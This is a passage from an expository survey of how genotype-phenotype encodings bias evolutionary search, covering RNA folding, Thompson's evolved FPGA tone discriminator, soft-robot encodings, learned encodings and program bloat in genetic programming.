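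High mutation rates weaken the effect of mutation bias. The odds rule assumes that neither variant is in the population at the start. When Stoltzfus began his simulations with each variant in 0.5% of the population, mutation bias made essentially no difference, because the two variants competed directly under selection. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) describes simulations of protein evolution in which the bias had its full effect when the population size times the mutation rate was about 0.0001. Most of the effect disappeared as that product rose from 0.01 to 1. *Mutation bias interacts with composition bias to influence adaptive evolution* (Cano and Payne, 2020) likewise reports that mutation bias did not change the chance of reaching the highest peak when many mutations competed at once.

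An evolutionary algorithm with a large population and frequent mutation may therefore escape the bias between two phenotypes that both appear early, but this does not help with phenotypes too rare to appear during the run. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, simulated RNA molecules, with a sequence of 20 chemical letters as the genotype and the strand's folded shape as the phenotype. The typical time to find a shape was inversely proportional to the probability that a mutation produces it. After two billion generations, the population had not found over 42% of the shapes that were one mutation away from some genotype of the starting shape. Schaper and Louis estimated that finding them all would take more than ten trillion generations.

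They named this effect, in which the fitter shape never gets to compete, the "arrival of the frequent". They distinguished it from the "survival of the flattest", in which both shapes are present and the one with more genotypes can win at high mutation rates because fewer of its offspring are defective.

Experiments on bacteria provide direct evidence that changing mutation alone can change how they evolve. Cano and colleagues review one by Horton and colleagues on two strains of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that had lost the ability to move. One strain adapted through the same single-letter mutation more than 95% of the time, while the other adapted through mutations in various genes. When Horton and colleagues removed the frequently mutating site from the first strain and built it into the second, without altering any protein, the strains swapped ways of adapting.

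In another experiment described in the same review, MacLean and colleagues exposed 284 cultures of a related bacterium to an antibiotic. The measured rates at which resistance mutations arose varied 30-fold, while their chances of taking over varied only about twofold. The two mutations that evolved most often were in the middle of the fitness range.

### Why the common shapes are simple

Martin and colleagues also measured the complexity of each biomorph by how briefly a computer could describe its picture. They found simple shapes that were common and simple shapes that were rare, but none that were both complex and common. This fits a general bound on phenotype frequency, known as simplicity bias:

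P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x)+b)

Here P(x) is the frequency of phenotype x, K(x) is the estimated length in bits of its shortest description, and a and b are constants that depend on the encoding. The formula does not include the objective. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the highest frequency a phenotype can have, so ten extra bits lower it by a factor of 1,024.

Dawkins's monkey, typing at random, has to hit 1,000 correct keys to type "01" 500 times in a row. If the keyboard feeds a computer that runs whatever the monkey types, a 21-character program is enough to print the same string. A genotype works like that program because the encoding carries out its instructions. When a shape needs only short instructions, the rest of the genotype is free to vary.

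*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) outlines a counting argument for the bound. Anyone who has the encoding can list every phenotype with its frequency, P. A standard code can then give each phenotype a label of about log₂(1/P) bits, which is about ten bits for a frequency of 1 in 1,024. The encoding and the label together describe the phenotype completely, so a frequent phenotype must have a short description if the encoding is simple.

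A shape's complexity alone does not determine how common it is. Dingle and colleagues compare two folded RNA shapes of equal complexity and find that one is about 560 times as frequent as the other. The rarer shape contains several isolated chemical bonds, which are physically hard to form.

In *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the bound on five models, including one of seal teeth and one of daily biological rhythms. This version bounds the probability that one mutation turns shape x into shape y, using only the extra information needed to describe y when x is known. It gave useful estimates in every model except perhaps a simple protein model, but it rarely met all three of the study's standards of prediction.

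In *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) studied cubes that stick together according to rules about their faces. The share of rule sets that build a given structure fell exponentially with the information needed to specify its assembly. The most frequent structures were highly symmetrical, but symmetry alone did not determine frequency. A row of four cubes has the same symmetry as a square of four but needs considerably more information, because its cubes cannot reuse the same rules as effectively.

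### The shapes of RNA in nature

Natural RNA can be used to test whether such a bias shows up in what billions of years of natural selection have produced, because nobody chose its encoding. The laws of chemistry determine how a sequence folds into a shape. In *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) generated between one and five million random sequences for each of six lengths, predicted their folded shapes by computer, and compared them with the shapes of natural RNA from a large database. They grouped the shapes by their main features, ignoring small details.

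The natural sequences had 225 different shapes, counting each length separately, and the random sequences produced 224 of them. Of the roughly 10^12 possible shapes at a length of 126 letters, only 68 appear in the database, and Martin and colleagues note that all 68 are among the 96 most frequent. A shape's frequency in nature also correlated closely with its frequency among the random sequences, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.95.

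The same software predicted the shapes of both the natural and random sequences, so an error in it could make the two sets look more alike than they are. But Dingle and colleagues found similar results with a second database, whose shapes came from comparing related sequences. This does not imply that natural RNA is random, since a random sequence with the right general shape would rarely do a useful job. They suggest that once evolution has found a good enough shape, selection mostly refines the sequence while keeping that shape.

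They also draw a parallel with neural networks, where the adjustable parameters correspond to the genotype and the function the network computes to the phenotype. In several networks, the probability that training arrived at a function was close to the probability of getting that function by choosing parameters at random from those that fit the same data.

Biologists disagree about how far such results extend. Critics of the work on mutation bias argue that such biases may be too small to overcome differences in fitness, and that selection could explain some of the same patterns. Dingle and colleagues answer that phenotype bias is usually much larger than mutation bias. They concede that one might expect selection to overwhelm the remaining differences in how common shapes are, among those common enough to be found, which makes the close match in frequencies more surprising.

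Sebastian Ocklenburg and Annakatrin Mundorf raised a different objection to a related claim, that evolution tends to produce symmetry. They pointed out that asymmetry is useful in brains. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, accept this and add that many complex or asymmetrical structures have clear functions. They predict that early forms should be simpler than later ones, because evolution has had less time to find rare variants, and that random mutations should tend to make structures simpler. Biologists could check both predictions.

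Many natural structures, such as virus shells, reuse a few parts many times. Agrawal and colleagues still leave open the central question of whether such designs are common because they work better or because evolution finds them more easily.

### What selection can still do

The bias is strong between simple and complex biomorphs but nearly absent among the complex ones. Martin and colleagues estimate that most of the shapes Dawkins illustrated in his book have only about two genotypes each, so a breeder choosing among such shapes would have little bias to overcome. Complex shapes are also common as a group. The roughly 9 million shapes with two genotypes account for about 40% of all genotypes, although any particular one almost never appears.

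Selection also mattered in the two-peak experiment, because neither target would have spread reliably without a fitness advantage over the starting shape. The rare shape did best when its advantage was much larger than the common shape's.

Selection over many steps can reach shapes that random search would almost never find. Dawkins once bred an insect-like biomorph but failed to write down its genes, and he needed a long time to breed it again even though he remembered the shapes along the way. Martin and colleagues reconstructed a search for a similar beetle, which has a frequency of about 9×10⁻⁸. The shortest path to it from a single dot takes 13 mutations, and a random walk would follow one particular path of that length with a probability of about 5×10⁻¹⁷. The search is far more likely to succeed if the objective gives a higher score at each step.

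This route depends on an objective that happens to rise at every intermediate shape, which Martin and colleagues regard as a weakness of Dawkins's example. They found another route that changes shape fewer times, with mutations in between that leave the drawing the same, so fewer intermediate shapes have to score well. The redundancy that makes simple shapes common can therefore also help a search reach a rare one.

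Selection cannot produce a shape that the encoding leaves out. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, Dawkins recalls increasing the number of genes from nine to sixteen, with new genes for body segments and several kinds of symmetry. This dramatically widened the range of biomorphs he could breed. He later tried to breed a starfish but never got five-way symmetry, according to *Speciation* (2016). Dawkins wrote that "the program itself would have to be rewritten" to produce it.

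## A circuit evolved on a chip without the usual design rules

When Dawkins enlarged his search space, he could breed biomorphs that the old encoding had excluded. But if every candidate in a smaller space has some useful property, the user never needs to specify it, and a larger space may contain high-scoring candidates that lack it. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex encountered this problem in 1996, when he evolved an electronic circuit without the rules that digital designers follow.

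### A hundred cells and two tones

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading bits into its memory. He used only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 grid of cells. Each cell could compute a simple logical function, such as AND, and exchange signals with its four neighbours. The genotype was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, that set the cells' functions and connections. No setting could damage the chip, so the search could try any of the roughly 10^542 possible strings.

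The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. To score a candidate, the computer loaded it onto the real chip and fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the objective was:

fitness = |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

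The vertical bars mean that the sign does not matter, so either tone could produce the high output. Thompson set k₁ to 1/30,730.746 and k₂ to 1/30,527.973 so that a circuit that passes its input straight to its output scores zero. The two constants differ by less than 1%, but when both were 1, the search got stuck on such circuits, which formed a local optimum. The search also failed with an earlier objective that recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1.

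The population started as 50 random bit strings. Each generation kept the best candidate and bred 49 others, with a 70% chance of crossover and an average of 2.7 bit flips per string. The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts regardless of the input. The circuits had clearly improved after 650 generations, and by generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope except for rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000. The whole run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on the five-second tests. The final circuit produced a steady 0 volts for the low tone and 5 volts for the high one, and switched between them with no visible delay.

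### What digital designers rule out

Logic gates are made of transistors, whose voltages vary continuously. After a gate's input changes, its output takes a few nanoseconds to settle, and the time depends on the temperature and on small differences between chips. Designers usually deal with this variation by adding a clock, so that parts of the circuit pass on their results only when it ticks. As long as every voltage has settled at high or low by then, the exact delays don't matter.

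Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, point out that a designer who ignores a physical property must also suppress it, or the real circuit will not behave like the design. The clock does this for delays. Dividing a circuit into modules also helps because each module hides its unsettled voltages from the others. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, say such simplifications let people reduce an infinite space of circuits to a smaller space they are skilled at searching.

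Thompson left these rules out of the search space. Any cell could feed back into any other at any moment, and nothing required a voltage to settle. He also provided no clock and no external components that could serve as a timer, because either would have made the task trivial. The cells had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer than their own delays, which many people thought impossible. The experiment therefore made two changes at once, letting the circuit use the silicon's analogue behaviour and removing the usual means of keeping time.

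### What the circuit relied on

To find the working part of the circuit, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which eliminated about half the cells. A program then picked cells at random, fixed their outputs at 0 or 1, and left them fixed if performance did not suffer. Only 32 cells affected performance. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon, though he allowed that a genius might prove him wrong.

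Some of the cells that mattered had no path to influence the output. Fixing one of those in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay in switching. Fixing another severely damaged performance, even though nothing used the result it computed. Two active connections did pass through that cell. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis suggested that they affected timing, because they lie on or beside the paths of signals whose delays are critical. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips ever worked, and the physical effect the circuit uses to measure pulse length remained unexplained.

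The circuit's only time reference was the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. During the run the chip stayed within about 5 degrees of 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the high tone began dropping briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output for the low tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

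Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there. After 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, performance was perfect again. When he moved the new population back to the original region, its best circuit lost fitness. Performance also fell on another chip of the same model, but all these losses were fairly mild.

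An earlier simulation by Thompson and colleagues gave a more extreme result. They evolved a network of 100 logic gates to oscillate at 1 kHz, giving each gate a random but fixed delay of 1 to 5 nanoseconds. By generation 40, the best network oscillated at about 4 kHz, compared with 18 MHz for the best random one. When they drew new delays from the same range, the evolved network did no better than a random one.

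### What the rules had been supplying

Thompson's formula does not cover other chips or temperatures. A conventional digital circuit would still have worked under both changes, within the limits set by the chip's maker, because the usual design rules keep its behaviour from depending on exact delays. Those rules had therefore been acting as a hidden specification.

Let f_c(x) be the score of configuration x on chip c. If every x in the search space follows the digital rules, f_c(x) is practically the same for every working chip of that model, so the best candidate on one chip is also the best on the others. Without the rules, f_c(x) depends on c, and the search maximises the score on the one chip in the laboratory. Gordon and Bentley recommend judging an evolved circuit as a black box, by its behaviour alone. This gives the search more freedom, but properties that used to follow from how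 circuits worked must now be tested separately.

Thompson and his colleagues compared results with and without the design rules for a wheeled robot that had to avoid walls using two sonars. Thompson did not make this comparison for the tone experiment. The robot's controller was a 32-bit memory. The genotype set the memory's contents, the speed of a clock, and whether each signal had to wait for the clock. The objective rewarded the robot for staying near the middle of the room and for keeping moving.

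When evolution could choose whether each signal waited for the clock, the robot avoided walls very well after 35 generations. In three runs where every signal had to wait for the clock, the search never found a successful controller. Three runs with no clocked signals produced recognisable wall avoiders, but much worse ones. Only the rule about the clock had changed, so it made the difference between success and failure, although three runs of each kind is a small sample. The clocked controllers were also at a disadvantage because they lacked the timers to read the sonars and the circuits to regulate the motors that an engineer would add in a conventional design.

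### Putting the requirement into the test

Thompson and colleagues had foreseen the problem in 1995 and listed several remedies. The temperature or supply voltage could vary during testing, or each candidate could run on several chips or in several places on one chip. An encoding could force the circuit to repeat the same structure, so that each copy would have to work on a different part of the chip. Or evolution could resume whenever a circuit moved to new hardware. Varying the tests makes robustness part of the objective, while the repeating encoding would put that requirement back into the search space.

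After the tone experiment, Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures by heat pumps and run at a range of voltages. A candidate's score would depend on how well it performed under all these conditions. The chips could run in parallel, so evolution would take no longer, and the main expense would be equipment. He was not certain this would work, because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions. But the tone circuit already worked across the full range of temperatures that occurred during its evolution, which suggested that varying the test conditions could produce circuits that tolerated the variation.

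In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, Thompson (1998) then described such a set-up, the "Evolvatron", which exposed candidates to a controlled range of conditions that he called an operational envelope. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, presented a strategy for fitting a circuit's robustness to its task and its medium. They concluded that evolutionary design could include requirements other than behaviour, such as tolerance of faults. They were more cautious about practical value, and described useful but radically unconventional circuits as "in sight". Thompson and Layzell (2000) returned to robustness in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*.

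A rule in the search space, such as requiring a clock, and a test in the objective can both produce portable circuits, but they have different tradeoffs. A clock protects a circuit from every variation in delay within its timing margin, including untested combinations, but requiring one excludes circuits like the 32-cell one. Testing keeps those circuits in the search space, but it needs more hardware and gives no assurance about untested conditions.

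Mutation can also add a requirement that is not in the objective. In the robot's controller, flipping one bit of the genotype has the same effect as a fault that leaves one bit of the memory stuck at the wrong value. Survival of the flattest, which favours genotypes with few harmful mutations, should therefore make the population tolerant of such faults. The evolved controller was quite robust when Thompson and colleagues emulated all 32 faults, but they could not tell how much of this came from evolution and how much from the design of the memory. In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, Thompson proposed making fault tolerance part of the task specification.

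*Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers* describes a NASA system that resumes evolution when a circuit deteriorates. A processor detects the deterioration and evolves a new arrangement of the circuit's switches. The circuit therefore doesn't have to tolerate every condition in advance, but the equipment for evolving it has to travel with it.

### Other circuits on other chips

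Researchers at Bell Labs also evolved oscillators on FPGAs. According to *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), the circuits came close to their target frequencies, but the frequencies varied with temperature and between pieces of silicon. Running the chips below their specified voltage, which conventional designers would avoid, often gave more and better solutions.

This kind of work became difficult when Xilinx discontinued the series of chips Thompson had used. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit did, but makers of later chips kept this secret. Others eventually worked out the format of a modern chip. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Derek Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes a circuit evolved on 96 of that chip's cells to pulse about once a millisecond. The circuit reached the target within 100 generations, though its frequency varied by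 as much as 100 Hz.

The team loaded the circuit onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third pulsed at about 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. These results come from one circuit on a few chips, and in 2021 the team was still working on the tone discriminator. But the failures were more severe than those Thompson saw when he moved his circuit.

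Hand-designed circuits can vary between chips too. When Whitley and colleagues wired a simple unclocked oscillator by hand, it ran on all four chips they tried, but its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Leaving out the clock exposes any circuit to differences between chips, and a search that tests on only one chip does not select against circuits that magnify those differences.

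### Was the objective simply incomplete?

One reading of Thompson's result attributes it to an incomplete objective, not to anything special about the search space. A user who needs a circuit to work on every chip should include that requirement in the objective. Without it, a search that returns a circuit suited to one chip has met the objective, much like a software repair that passes an incomplete set of tests. The Bell Labs oscillators give this reading some support. They met their fitness goal by aliasing a harmonic of the target frequency, so the measurement accepted a signal at a multiple of the frequency the researchers wanted.

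But Thompson's formula would have been complete enough for choosing among clocked circuits. Testing a circuit on one chip at room temperature would have predicted its behavior on other chips fairly well, because the design rules made each circuit behave the same way on all of them. Without those rules, the same formula was inadequate. Whether an objective is complete therefore depends on the search space, and a user who enlarges that space may need to add requirements that nobody had noticed before.

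This answer is based on how clocked circuits generally behave, not on a clocked run of the tone experiment. It also does not show that evolution would have found a good clocked circuit. In the robot experiment, the runs that kept the clock rule produced no circuit worth moving to another chip.

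## Robots evolved from direct and from generative encodings

In a direct encoding, each gene sets a single part of the phenotype. Thompson's encoding was direct, so flipping one bit of the genotype changed one cell of the chip. Dawkins's biomorphs have a generative encoding, also called indirect or developmental. Their genotype is a set of instructions for building the whole, so changing one gene can change many lines at once.

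The difference between direct and generative encodings matters for robots because a robot usually moves well only if its legs or muscles work together. The usual objective measures only distance travelled, but an encoding that builds many parts from one instruction can produce this coordination.

### One mutation on a small grid

One common generative encoding is the compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network of mathematical functions. As Clune, Stanley and colleagues explain in *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity*, a CPPN draws a picture by taking the coordinates of each location in turn and producing an output that determines what goes there. Bell-shaped (Gaussian) functions create symmetry, and sine waves create repetition. Mutation can add a function or change the strength of a link between functions.

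Take a grid of five by five cells, with x and y both running from −2 to 2. A very simple CPPN might fill a cell when

e^(−x²/4) + v × S(y) > 0.5

The first term is a bell curve. It equals 1 in the middle column, 0.78 in the columns next to it and 0.37 at the edges. S(y) is a sine wave that equals 1 in the top, middle and bottom rows and −1 in the two rows between them. The link strength v starts at 0, which gives the picture on the left. A mutation that raises v to 0.4 gives the one on the right.

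```
. # # # .        # # # # #
. # # # .        . . # . .
. # # # .        # # # # #
. # # # .        . . # . .
. # # # .        # # # # #
```

This one mutation changes ten cells and turns a thick bar into a spine with three ribs. A direct encoding with one bit per cell would need ten specific bit flips to do the same, and the score might fall before all ten were made.

The direct encoding can express all 2^25 possible pictures, about 34 million, but only one in 1,024 is symmetrical from left to right. Every picture from this CPPN is symmetrical, because x² is the same for x and −x. The CPPN therefore can't fill just one corner cell, which the direct encoding can do with a single flip from an empty grid. A CPPN that gains more functions can break the symmetry, but symmetrical pictures still have a much higher phenotype frequency than under the direct encoding. *Full Domain Analysis in Fluid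 Dynamics* (2025) notes that users can add symmetry by including Gaussian functions, but that CPPNs are otherwise hard to constrain.

### Soft robots made of muscle and support

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved simulated soft robots with both kinds of encoding. Each robot occupied a grid of 10 by 10 by 10 cubes, called voxels. A voxel could be empty or contain one of four materials. Two were muscles that swelled and shrank by 20% in opposite phases, and the other two were soft and hard supporting tissue. Fitness was the distance the robot's centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles.

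The direct encoding stored 5,000 values, five for each voxel, with one for whether the voxel existed and one for each of the four materials. The CPPN computed the same five kinds of value from a voxel's coordinates and its distance from the centre. Cheney and colleagues ran each encoding 35 times, with 30 robots per generation for 1,000 generations.

The CPPN robots travelled much farther than the directly encoded ones. They had large patches of a single material, like tissues in an animal, so a whole block of muscle could expand together. They galloped, jumped or inched along. The directly encoded robots had materials scattered almost at random, and neighbouring voxels often worked against each other. At the end of the runs they still looked like the random robots at the start and had barely improved.

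Changing the objective also changed the bodies. In three further sets of CPPN runs, Cheney and colleagues penalised robots for their number of voxels, muscle voxels or contacts between voxels. Under the first penalty, for example, a robot that filled 400 of the 1,000 positions had its distance multiplied by 0.6. Robots evolved with a penalty on muscle used more supporting tissue, and three styles of movement evolved only in runs with a penalty. The list of materials also affected how robots moved, since those with only one material could do little more than jump or bounce.

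The two encodings also used different algorithms, which weakens the comparison between them. The CPPNs evolved with NEAT, which starts with small networks, enlarges them gradually and protects new designs from early competition. The direct encoding used a standard genetic algorithm. Cheney and colleagues credit some of the CPPNs' success to the networks' gradual growth.

Candiello, Mekkattu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Low-Dimensional Design Embedding for Joint Optimization of Shape, Material*, avoided this problem by using the same optimiser and budget of 10,000 simulations for both encodings. They evolved a jumping robot with 343 voxels. One encoding had a separate material value for each voxel. The other spread a coarse grid of smooth, overlapping bumps over the body, and each parameter set the height of one bump. Both produced robots that jumped, but the voxel encoding again gave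 scattered muscle. It also used more muscle, which the objective penalised, and scored worse overall. The bump encoding gave compact blocks of muscle and used 57 parameters instead of 346.

In a second task, swimming, they compared the bumps with a small neural network that works much like a CPPN. The two encodings had almost the same number of parameters. The objective rewarded forward movement and penalised sideways drift, rotation and large amounts of muscle. Searching with the bumps produced a robot that swam nearly straight, but searching with the network consistently produced one that had no muscle and did not move.

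That robot is probably a local optimum because it avoids the muscle penalty, but the objective scores the swimmer far higher. The original objective was adequate for the other encoding, but Candiello and colleagues had to double the reward for forward movement before the network produced a swimmer. Even then, it made no progress for about half the run, and the final robot drifted sideways.

### Regular and irregular problems

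Coordinated movement favours an encoding that produces repetition, so Clune and colleagues tested what happens when a problem requires less regularity. They define regularity as how far a description of something can be compressed, usually because the thing has symmetry or repeated parts.

The experiments used HyperNEAT to evolve neural networks. In HyperNEAT, a CPPN takes the positions of two nodes in a larger network and returns the weight of the connection between them. The main comparison was with FT-NEAT, which is the same algorithm except that it encodes each weight in its own gene. The experiments on the walking task also included ordinary NEAT, a direct encoding that can add nodes.

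| Task | What varied | HyperNEAT better | Direct encoding better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a list of 81 weights | Share of weights with the same value | 100% | 80% or less |
| Copy each of 49 inputs to its assigned output | Share of outputs in the same row or column as their inputs | Every version | None |
| Walk on four legs | Faulty joints, out of 12 | 0 or 1 | 8 or 12 |

In the versions missing from the table, no encoding clearly did best. When 90% of the target weights were the same, HyperNEAT set every weight to the common value within a few generations, but then failed for hundreds of generations to set the other 10% to their own target values.

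With 49 inputs, HyperNEAT won every version of the copying task because each input needs the same pattern, with one link on and the rest off. HyperNEAT's lead shrank on smaller grids, where the pattern repeats fewer times, and the direct encoding eventually overtook it.

In the walking task, fitness depended only on how far the robot travelled in six simulated seconds. Some runs included faulty joints, each with a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees, so the legs no longer responded alike. With no faulty joints, all 50 HyperNEAT runs produced regular gaits, in which the legs moved in unison or one leg moved opposite to the other three. Most of the directly encoded robots flailed, tripped or cartwheeled. When Clune and colleagues removed the time limit, only the HyperNEAT robots kept going beyond six seconds on average. The encoding had produced gaits that lasted, although the objective did not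 test for this.

They also changed the order in which the four legs appeared in the network's grid. This did not affect the robot or the objective. Most runs still produced a gait with all four legs in unison, but the other gaits followed the order closely:

- All four gaits in which the left legs moved opposite to the right legs evolved when the left legs were next to each other in the grid.
- All seven gaits in which the front legs moved opposite to the back legs evolved when the front legs were next to each other.
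- When one leg moved opposite to the other three, it was the last leg in the order in 23 of 25 cases.

Clune and colleagues then combined the encodings in an algorithm called HybrID. It evolves a network with HyperNEAT, turns each weight into a separate gene, and continues with FT-NEAT. On the walking task, HybrID scored 5%, 10%, 27%, 64% and 44% higher than HyperNEAT when the robot had 0, 1, 4, 8 and 12 faulty joints, although the first two differences were not statistically significant. It also scored higher than both direct encodings at every number of faulty joints.

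In the networks they inspected, the second stage kept the overall pattern from the first and adjusted individual weights. FT-NEAT alone had the same objective and could have expressed all of those networks, but it did worse because a search that starts from random weights rarely reaches them.

### Similar scores from different encodings

A generative encoding can change a population without improving its scores. In *The Cost of Becoming*, Saad Saoud (2026) evolved 34-number controllers for a simulated walking robot. In the direct encoding, the 34 genes set the controller's values. In the developmental encoding, they set the starting state of a process whose parts interact repeatedly to produce the final controller. Both encodings used the same starting genotypes, variation operators, objective and number of evaluations. Results are medians over 30 pairs of runs.

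| Measure | Direct | Developmental |
|---|---|---|
| Best final fitness | 1.610 | 1.475 |
| Diversity of the final population | 2.034 | 3.079 |
| Viable offspring after mutation | 91% | 65% |
| Viable offspring after crossover | 99.7% | 76% |
| Offspring's fitness minus parents' average, after crossover | −0.16 | −0.77 |

The difference in final fitness could easily be due to chance (p = 0.213), while the other differences were large and consistent. The developmental controllers also lost less fitness when one module failed. Comparing only the final scores would have missed these differences. But the experiment covers one developmental process on one kind of robot, and its results differ from those for HyperNEAT, whose mutated offspring did better than those of the direct encodings. About 5.8% of HyperNEAT's offspring were more than 20 times as fit as their parents, compared with less than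 0.4% for either direct encoding.

Generative encodings also differ in how easy they are to search. *Understanding fitness landscapes in morpho-evolution via local optima networks* (Thomson, Hart and colleagues, 2024) compared three encodings for two-dimensional robots that had to travel as far as possible over gentle hills: a direct encoding, a CPPN and an L-system, which is a grammar whose rules build a body by repeatedly adding parts. The study mapped the local optima of each encoding with 30 runs of hill climbing and random jumps. The L-system was the easiest to search, while the CPPN had many poor local optima that were hard to escape.

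Their CPPN may have been at a disadvantage because it took as input a part's depth in the tree of connections, its parent's type and its angle of attachment, whereas the CPPN for the soft robots took positions in space.

### Selection against the encoding

Selection partly overcomes the encoding's bias in some experiments. In *Morphological Evolution*, Aaron, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues (2022) analysed 594,000 simulated robots made of spherical segments. They evolved each of nine random starting populations at 11 mutation rates for 100 generations, selecting for distance travelled.

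The developmental program lengthens a branch until the newest segment has no free attachment point, and only then starts another. The designers therefore expected long bodies, but most bodies in the first generation, before any selection, were highly branched. The designers suggest that by favouring length, the rule also creates more places where a new branch can start.

Selection widened the range of bodies to include more elongated ones. Bodies in the last generation were smaller but still tended to branch. Aaron and colleagues compared the populations with random walks that imitated a developmental bias. At most mutation rates, the relation between changes in branches and changes in segments matched these walks in the first 50 generations but not in the last 50. This is consistent with a developmental influence that weakened as selection continued. But they did not repeat the experiment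 with another developmental program, so branching might also have persisted because it helped the robots move.

Different encodings can also lead to similar bodies. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* describes CPPN robots that resembled the L-system robots of an earlier study. In both studies, evolution favoured robots with few limbs, and the earlier one often produced a single long limb, like a snake. The objective may have influenced the bodies more than the encoding did. When the CPPN robots could learn during their lifetimes, however, the number of limbs rose over the generations.

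*Constrained by Design* (Miras, 2021) compared a CPPN directly with an L-system and found that they led to very different robots. Each run rewarded unusual bodies for about 50 generations, to rule out an unlucky start as the cause of any difference, and then rewarded speed for 100 generations. The similarity in the other study therefore does not hold for these encodings in general.

A single rule in the decoder can visibly affect the robots that evolve. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* describes a system that always put a ring-shaped base around a robot's head so that other components would have somewhere to attach. Together with the size limits of the 3D printer, this rule led to many flat, ring-shaped robots, although nobody had asked for that shape.

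### Encodings learned from good solutions

People designed all the encodings described so far. Gaier and colleagues instead had a program learn one from solutions that had already scored well. Their test problem was a flat robot arm with 20, 200 or 1,000 joints that had to place its tip at a given point. Many combinations of joint angles reach the same point, and the objective favoured those in which the angles varied little. The method has three steps:

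1. A search called MAP-Elites divides the area within the arm's reach into 1,950 regions and keeps the best solution found for each.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then restores it, learns to summarise these solutions in 10 numbers for the smallest arm and 32 for the others.
3. The restoring half of the network becomes the encoding. A search varies the 10 or 32 numbers, and the network turns them into joint angles.

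Gaier and colleagues alternated between the first two steps, so the encoding improved along with the solutions. They also kept ordinary mutation of the joint angles. When they left it out on the 20-joint arm, the search explored too little and ended with worse results than plain MAP-Elites.

They then discarded the solutions, kept the encoding and searched again. The new search filled the regions after 10,000 evaluations, about five per region, and matched the quality of a direct encoding with several orders of magnitude fewer evaluations. It needed fewer evaluations partly because it had fewer numbers to vary, but also because the encoding could express little besides almost optimal solutions, so new solutions were almost optimal as soon as they appeared.

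In a final test, the objective measured only how close the tip came to a target and no longer rewarded similar joint angles. The search with the learned encoding still found solutions with similar angles, and it hit the targets more precisely than the search with the direct encoding ever did. The written objective in the first search had included a preference for similar angles. The encoding carried that preference over from the earlier scores, so it acted as a hidden specification in the final test.

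That helps if the user still wants similar joint angles, but hinders the search if a new task needs different ones. A learned encoding can produce only solutions that resemble its examples. Gaier and colleagues compare it to a network trained on white faces, which will never generate a black face. Changing the objective cannot remove this limit, so the search also has to vary the joint angles directly.

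## Program size in genetic programming, which the fitness function never mentions

The bit strings, biomorphs and circuits described so far all have genotypes of a fixed length. In genetic programming, the search can change how many parts a program has. The usual fitness function scores only what a program does, so size does not affect the score. Programs nevertheless tend to grow far larger than their task requires. Researchers call this bloat, and they have disagreed since the 1990s about how much selection, the operators and the space of programs each contribute to it.

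### Programs as trees

Standard genetic programming stores each program as a tree. Every function is a node with a branch for each input, and the branches end in leaves, which are variables or constants. The expression x·x + 1 has five nodes: the addition at the top, the multiplication below it, and the leaves x, x and 1. A subtree is a node and everything below it.

Subtree crossover picks a node in each of two parents and swaps the subtrees that start there. Subtree mutation replaces a subtree with a new random one. In the curve example, the swap that produced x·(x + 1) + 1 also produced a second offspring, the single leaf x. The parents, x·x + 1 and x + 1, have 8 nodes in total (5 + 3), and so do the offspring (7 + 1).

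Some growth is useful, because the small random programs at the start of a run may be too simple to solve the problem. Bloat is growth that brings little or no improvement in the score. Average program size often stays level for several generations and then climbs quickly. Bloated programs take longer to run, are hard to read, and may do badly on new inputs.

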